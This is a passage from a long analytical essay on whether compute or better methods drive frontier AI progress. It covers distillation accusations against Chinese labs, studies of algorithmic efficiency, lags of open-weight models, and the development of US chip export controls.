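The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. Billions of tokens are very few next to the trillions used in pre-training, although the R1 experiment shows how much a model can learn from a few billion good ones. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but according to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 came out that January and was updated in May. DeepSeek could have used the two American models for later versions of V3, but not within the period the agencies give.

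The agencies make a more specific accusation against Moonshot, that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot had only weeks to use the data before unveiling K3 in July. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation clearly explains some of K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, and attributes many to the model's size of 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot also made discoveries of its own. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* describes two new design features that help information persist across the model's layers. Moonshot says these features made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute and data into capability.

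China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a "common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the US used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", which applies the innovation account to China. NDTV, citing an American official, reports that in private talks in July Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

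On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese labs "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that he also threatened sanctions. If Chinese labs can't progress without American models to copy, rules that slowed American labs would slow Chinese ones too, which would greatly weaken Sacks's argument against regulation. His argument is stronger if Chinese labs can innovate on their own, and Kimi K3 suggests they partly can.

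### Withholding the strongest models

Outsiders can distil only the models they can reach, so developers can protect a model by restricting access to it. They also have milder defences. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports several from the advisory. Developers can shorten the reasoning they show to suspected distillers, vary the style of the replies, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. But distillation is difficult to detect when a network of resellers mixes distillation requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

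A lab can avoid the problem of detecting distillation by keeping its best model private or limiting it to selected customers, but it loses revenue when it needs money for chips. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute counts that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Withholding a model limits distillation much more than it limits the spread of ideas, because researchers can still change jobs and rivals can still learn that something is possible.

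Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Rivals may not be able to copy that advantage from a model's answers. A lab that withheld its best model from everyone would give up that feedback too.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April Epoch AI concluded that inventing, copying and distilling were all unlikely to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

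Poorer labs have some advantages in inventing new methods. Their limited resources give them more reason to look for efficient methods, and they have less to lose if a risky training run fails. DeepSeek has produced well-regarded methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But richer labs can test more ideas and afford more of the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for price differences. Epoch AI also points out that modern language models built on the transformer, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute, but thinks it significant that they came from labs that had plenty.

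Copying saves a poorer lab the cost of finding out what works, but the lab still has to train the model. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai still devote a large share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need by copying. Leading labs also adopt methods from poorer ones, especially from open labs, whose papers and models are available to everyone.

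Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three, though its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation along with other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is another possible example, since people comparing its answers with GPT-5's preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI takes such cases to mean that distillation can reduce compute needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, and far more on narrow ones. It doubts the saving reaches tenfold, partly because the student model also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

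These are one analyst's judgements, and Epoch AI presents them as weak guesses. But combined with the growth rate of training runs, they roughly match the observed gap between American and Chinese models. Suppose distillation and copying together cut the compute a poorer lab needs by a factor of four, without helping the leader. A tenfold gap in compute then becomes an effective gap of 2.5, and if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the poorer lab is about seven months behind instead of 17. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The factor of four is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out methods that both sides share, so the match may be partly luck. Still, poorer labs are evidently making up a good part of the difference.

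### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago a leading model first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI uses its capabilities index, and Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, uses a specialised version of Epoch AI's index. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on tests by AISI.

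| Who is behind whom | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, behind the best public closed model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
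| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI, in The Decoder |

The trend is unclear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, compared with this year's four, while AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was previously six to ten months and has since fallen. Measuring the lag on a single date can also mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. It will drop when a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, says the gap "resets every release cycle".

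The true gap is probably larger than most of these numbers. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, a smaller lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now", which is consistent with faster progress.

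Despite all the copying, no lab with much less compute has taken the overall lead. NDTV reports that in July Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely followed coding leaderboard. But every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to its latest update was American, and Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison in December.

Among labs that all have plenty of chips, compute predicts their models' ranking less well. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 7.6 times the training compute of GPT-5, released a month later. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, a difference within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with roughly a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute, although its developers could draw on six more months of discoveries from the whole field. A large training run evidently doesn't guarantee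 a lead, and comparisons like these are the best support for the innovation account.

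## Measuring the contribution of compute against that of better methods

Grok 4 and GPT-5 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much compute matters. Some researchers instead look for statistical patterns across hundreds of models, while others train small models and change one thing at a time. Both approaches need to measure compute and methods in a common unit, which is usually compute.

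### A common unit

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match its results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function, f, of the old method's compute, C. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new one with compute C / f(C), so a gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. "Method" here covers everything except compute, including the network's design, the training procedure and the data.

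When the gain is the same at every scale, it is simply the A in the formula for effective compute, E = A × C. Take a lab with ten times the compute of its rival, and suppose the rival's methods are four times as efficient. Then

E₁ / E₂ = 10 × 1/4 = 2.5,

so the lab with more chips still leads by 2.5 times.

The formula doesn't show how much better the leader's model would be. That depends on how steeply performance rises with compute.

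### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the slope from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

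Here yᵢ is the score of model i, corrected for guessing, and cᵢ is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50%. The term δₜ captures improvements that all developers shared by period t, and νⱼ captures whatever makes developer j more efficient than others (its "secret sauce"). The remainder, εᵢ, includes factors such as how well the developer tuned that model.

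The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer. For a model that scores 50%, this raises the odds from 1 to e^0.79, or about 2.2, which gives a score of 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%. Another tenfold increase would raise the score to 83%. The 2.5-fold lead in the example above would raise a score of 50% to only about 58%.

The same slope, β, converts the other terms into compute, so an effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). By this measure, shared methods became 7.5 times as efficient between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is roughly a factor of 3.5 per year, although nearly all of the gain had appeared by the middle period.

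Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show that they had any advantage. Efficiency also varied greatly among models from a single company. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. That difference is larger than a tenfold gap in compute between two labs, so a well-made model from the lab with less compute can beat a badly made one from the lab with more, though doing so repeatedly is harder.

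However, "secret sauce" is a broad category that includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers (distillation). Some of a company's apparent skill may therefore come from compute that another company paid for.

### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Mertens and colleagues also compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. Their equation divides the increase as follows:

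| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared improvements in methods | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

The paper concludes that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It bases this on decompositions of two models' scores, which attribute 77% of the first and 88% of the second to compute. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models. For GPT-4.5, compute explains more than the whole increase in performance, because the model used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models did.

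The 5,000-fold figure depends heavily on an uncertain number for GPT-4.5's compute, which comes from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. At about 4 × 10^27 operations, it is some eight times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, frontier compute grew at most about 630-fold. With the same slope, compute would then account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points, still most of the increase.

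Mertens and colleagues checked their results by removing all 16 models whose compute figures came from that website. The best remaining late model was DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Its log-odds rose by about 1.8. Compute contributed 1.5 and shared methods 0.7, nearly half as much, while the other two terms were negative. Compute was still the largest contributor, but its lead was smaller than the headline figure suggests.

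The comparison between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 shows why the best model of early 2025 was better than the best of 2023, but not why one lab was ahead of another in 2025. A separate regression in the paper, on 61 large models from major developers, comes closer to explaining the gap between labs. Among these models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 61%. Converted into compute as before, the paper's coefficients imply that shared methods improved about 50-fold and that xAI was about 50 times as efficient as Meta.

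Those two conversions are very rough because the sample is small and errors in the compute estimates tend to flatten the measured slope, which inflates any figure divided by it. The conversions still suggest that, among labs that already have a lot of compute, methods matter more than the 80–90% figure implies. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute. Their evidence is strong for thousandfold gaps in compute but much weaker for tenfold gaps.

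Methods mattered far more away from the frontier. The training compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared methods and company methods contributed about equally to the fall. Including small developers makes the fall nearly 8,000-fold.

The main results rest on one benchmark. In a second analysis, using difficult mathematics problems, compute's shares at the frontier are similar (75% falling to 73%), but the shared gain in efficiency is 11-fold and the spread between models from the same developer is 186-fold. The data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models because there were no figures for the compute they use while answering. Including them makes frontier progress less dependent on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

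### Ideas that pay off at scale

The equation represents a better method as a fixed multiplier that helps a small lab as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues, also mostly at MIT and including one researcher from the first study, tested that assumption by experiment. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others had estimated statistically in 2024 that training methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's group tried to find out where that improvement came from.

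First they ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A newer method of encoding each word's position in a passage, for example, reduced it by a factor of 1.44. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, which shows that improvements can overlap.

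Adding published estimates for changes the ablations didn't cover, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The second set of experiments suggested an explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time) at a range of sizes. For each design they measured how quickly the reducible error, meaning the part that more training can remove, falls as compute rises:

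- LSTM: error proportional to C^−0.067
- Transformer: error proportional to C^−0.093

Setting the two errors equal shows how much less compute the transformer needs. This compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower error. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 times at the scale of 2017's training runs and several hundred times at the scale of 2023's.

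A better split of compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on making models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that labs should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two recipes give similar results in smaller runs but diverge in large ones.

At 2023 scale, the full reconstruction looks like this:

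| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply together, the shares are calculated from their logarithms, which can be added. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed log gain. The reconstructed total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small improvements might account for the difference.

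The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI describes the results as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Extrapolating that far makes the total very sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes. Changing the difference between the slopes by up to 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves stay fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent changes remain responsible for most of the gain throughout that range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and LSTMs might have scaled better with similar effort.

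*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may even understate how much depends on scale. Their reconstruction counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Other experiments found a gain of sevenfold or twentyfold in larger runs, and found that it keeps growing with scale. Filtering the training data, by contrast, seems to help small runs but may hurt very large ones.

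### Why the line between ideas and infrastructure blurs

Nobody can cleanly divide the credit between compute and a method whose value depends on compute. A lab with 2023's compute but no transformer would have got results that the transformer could match with a few hundredths or thousandths of that compute, but the transformer would have been a much smaller improvement if compute had not grown. Using an earlier version of the MIT reconstruction, Forethought reports a 21,400-fold gain from better methods with compute growing as it did, but only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the measured progress in methods would not have happened without larger runs.

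Every lab can use the transformer, but labs with more chips gain more from it. Based on the measured slopes, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 19% with transformers, compared with about 14% with LSTMs.

Compute also helps researchers recognise good ideas. The transformer's advantage would have been harder to notice in a very small experiment, and reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. Small experiments can also make methods look better than they are. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as describing many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab with few chips may therefore overlook a method it could have thought of, or adopt one that fails at larger scale.

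Scale also undermines any single figure for the speed of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because that gain is twofold at every scale.

Ideas still matter. The transformer was an idea, and no amount of spending on LSTMs would have been a sensible substitute. But these findings weaken a version of the innovation account in which a clever lab can make up for a shortage of chips with a steady supply of better methods. In this reconstruction, many of those methods were small improvements, and the largest gains needed large training runs.

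### The falling cost of catching up

Followers have an easier task than leaders because they only need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly that becomes cheaper. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its method has three steps:

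1. Choose a score on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability.
2. List the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model.
3. Fit a line through them to find how fast the required compute fell.

Repeating this for different scores with models from 2023 to 2025 gives a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

A critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When MIRI's researcher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong.

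There are better reasons to distrust the exact numbers. The estimated rate is about twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at another. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach the score with the 30,000-fold rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in methods. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,000-fold a year, which isn't believable either. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, and the estimate excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use when answering. MIRI itself expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

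Labs could catch up very quickly without contradicting the finding that compute drives the frontier, because distilling and copying can't take a lab past it. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found at the 15% score is an example of the same catching up in different data.

### Estimates that include reasoning models

The data in the larger MIT study ended just as reasoning models became the main route to better performance. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists its August 2025 finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the early gain on two tests of science and mathematics was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

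In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks, including results for reasoning models, into one scale of capability. They estimated how much capability rises with compute by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, then attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The range across three Llama families is onefold (no improvement) to 50-fold, because each family has only four models and one family gives a much flatter slope than the others.

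In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the available estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Labs publish very little about the compute they use in post-training, and labs with more compute may also have better methods, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate statistically. Ho accepts that this second problem could mean his own earlier estimate of the growth rate was as much as nine times too high.

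If training runs grow fivefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 17 months to reach the leader's current level without better methods. If methods also become g times as efficient each year at reaching that level, the wait falls to 12 × ln(10) / ln(5g) months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate it corresponds to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compute growth alone | 17 months |
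| 3-fold | The 2024 statistical estimate, for pre-training | 10 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 8 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 7 months |
| 16- to 60-fold | MIRI | 5 to 6 months |

Tenfold progress is consistent with the average seven-month lag of Chinese models, but so is slower progress combined with more distillation, so the lag can't show which estimate is right.

Ho also doubts that "algorithmic progress" is the right name for what these studies measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their designs are too similar to account for that. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference, along with methods that help more at larger scales.

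*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known estimates that imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model, so their agreement does not confirm that rate. On running costs, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that newer open reasoning models tend to get more accuracy on academic benchmarks from the compute they use. It also finds that 97% of the models tested used more compute on questions they got wrong than on ones they got right.

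### Compute as an input to research

The estimates so far count only the compute used in the final training run. Denain and Wu found that labs spend most of their research budgets on experiments instead, and that this is true even of followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a lab that can learn from the leaders what works, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, though this understates the share because the total still includes the cost of video research.

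Whether a lab can replace experiments with more or better researchers matters to both accounts. If it can, a lab with few chips can still produce new methods by hiring talented people. If it can't, a shortage of chips slows its discoveries as well as its training runs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

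F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is the work of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for a lack of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits the result. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. In their first model, σ is 2.58. If compute and researchers start equal and have equal weight, quadrupling the researchers while holding compute fixed would multiply research effort by about 2.3.

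The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive, even though raw compute has become much cheaper, because the largest models have grown so much. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, quadrupling the number of researchers would add nothing.

The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data don't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the later finding that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, though the two sources may define training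 differently. The assumption especially weakens the second model because it fixes the number of large experiments each lab could run, which is one of the quantities the model is meant to examine.

The value of σ may also vary with the kind of research. A team can probably improve a data filter with many small tests, while a new network design may need a few large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several other inputs that could become bottlenecks if they are strong complements, including human labour, data, training compute and the compute needed to run AI systems as researchers. AI that speeds up AI research would add to L, so how much it would help a lab with few chips also depends on σ, which is uncertain.

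Labs could test this directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. Epoch AI suggests studying what happens when compute limits researchers, and also repeating the ablations in much larger training runs. Few organisations outside the leading labs could afford those runs.

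## The control account: who holds the chips and whether they can be withheld

If compute drives most progress at the frontier, a government that could keep chips from a rival would have real influence over who leads. According to the control account, the United States can do this. The argument has five steps:

1. Building and running frontier AI takes very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and stop them at a border, which nobody can do with an idea.
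3. Only a few companies can make the chips, or the machines and memory needed for them.
4. The United States and its allies have legal authority over nearly all of those companies.
5. They can therefore decide how much compute a rival gets, and so how well it competes.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire goes furthest, arguing that the United States leads only because of its access to compute. McGuire considers China equal or superior in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, agrees that "it all comes down to compute".

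RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the country with more chips would still gain more from AI because it could use the models on a larger scale. This version of the control account is harder to refute, since a Chinese model at the top of a leaderboard is no evidence against it.

### Weaponized interdependence

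The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism in a 2019 article called "Weaponized Interdependence". International networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because it is convenient to use the hub that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks in 2012.

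A state benefits from authority over a hub only if its laws and agencies can compel the hub's owner to act. But using that authority gives every country that fears being targeted next a reason to build a way around the hub.

Capri describes both powers in AI, obtaining others' data and cutting others off. The CLOUD Act requires American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Capri thinks this could include users' prompts, a model's responses, and the times of both. As an example of cutting others off, he notes that in 2020 American regulators blocked an undersea cable backed by Google and Meta from connecting to Hong Kong. Chinese labs rely on American-owned cables to collect foreign data and serve foreign customers.

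These powers look weaker than control of chips. Data can often take another route, and China is laying its own cables. An open-weight model running on a customer's own machines leaves no record with an American cloud company. A lab that can't get chips has fewer alternatives, so the control account depends mostly on the chip supply chain.

### From lithography to software

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer in 2018. After American pressure, the government let the licence lapse in 2019, and ASML did not ship the machine. The United States also has influence over ASML because the machines contain American technology.

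SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints each fine pattern in several exposures. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to building up a detailed image with several simpler stencils. In 2022 SMIC used the method to make "7-nanometre" class chips (smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips), which many experts had thought impossible. But the extra exposures slow production and raise costs. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the 5-nanometre class this decade. CSIS mentions reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, planned volume production with its own EUV machine by 2027, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

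TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. The process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production. American rules prohibit TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, but enforcement has been poor. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (individual pieces of silicon) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

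An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor to feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM.

According to Capri, Nvidia has roughly 85% of the world market for the graphics processors used to train frontier models. Switching to another supplier is hard because developers have written most AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

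| Stage | Leading suppliers | Who can block it | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Older machines, several exposures |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | SMIC, at about half the density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, starting to expand |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
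| Software | Nvidia (CUDA) | United States, but only partly | Huawei's CANN, years behind |
| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies | China | Dominant |

The United States doesn't control this chain alone. It claims authority over many foreign products because their makers use American technology, but it needs allied governments to cooperate. Capri accepts that the American position depends on Asian manufacturers and expects Taiwan and South Korea to stay loyal because they want to keep their earnings. But they lose sales whenever Washington tightens the rules. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, and that allied firms need a large enough market outside China to justify their investments.

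### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio of about seven to one matches Dan Wang's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

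The two percentages are similar by coincidence. The 72% measures where chips are, while the 71% measures who owns them, and American companies own many chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and its figures for China exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had access to only about 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

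Companies that own AI chips could withhold them from labs, much as governments withhold them from countries. Google could stop renting chips to Anthropic, but it would lose a large customer. A government, by contrast, can order a company to refuse a sale that the company wants to make.

### How the American controls developed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which met the rules by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. CSIS counts 790,000 sales of these chips in China before the department extended the ban to them a year later.

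The October 2023 rules measured a chip's processing power relative to its size instead of the speed of its connections. They also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to prevent resale, and added chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for China. Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

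In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader plan that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American law, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

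On December 8, 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials thought selling this older chip while withholding the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. Among other conditions, the January 2026 rules capped shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use and required independent testers in the United States to check the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

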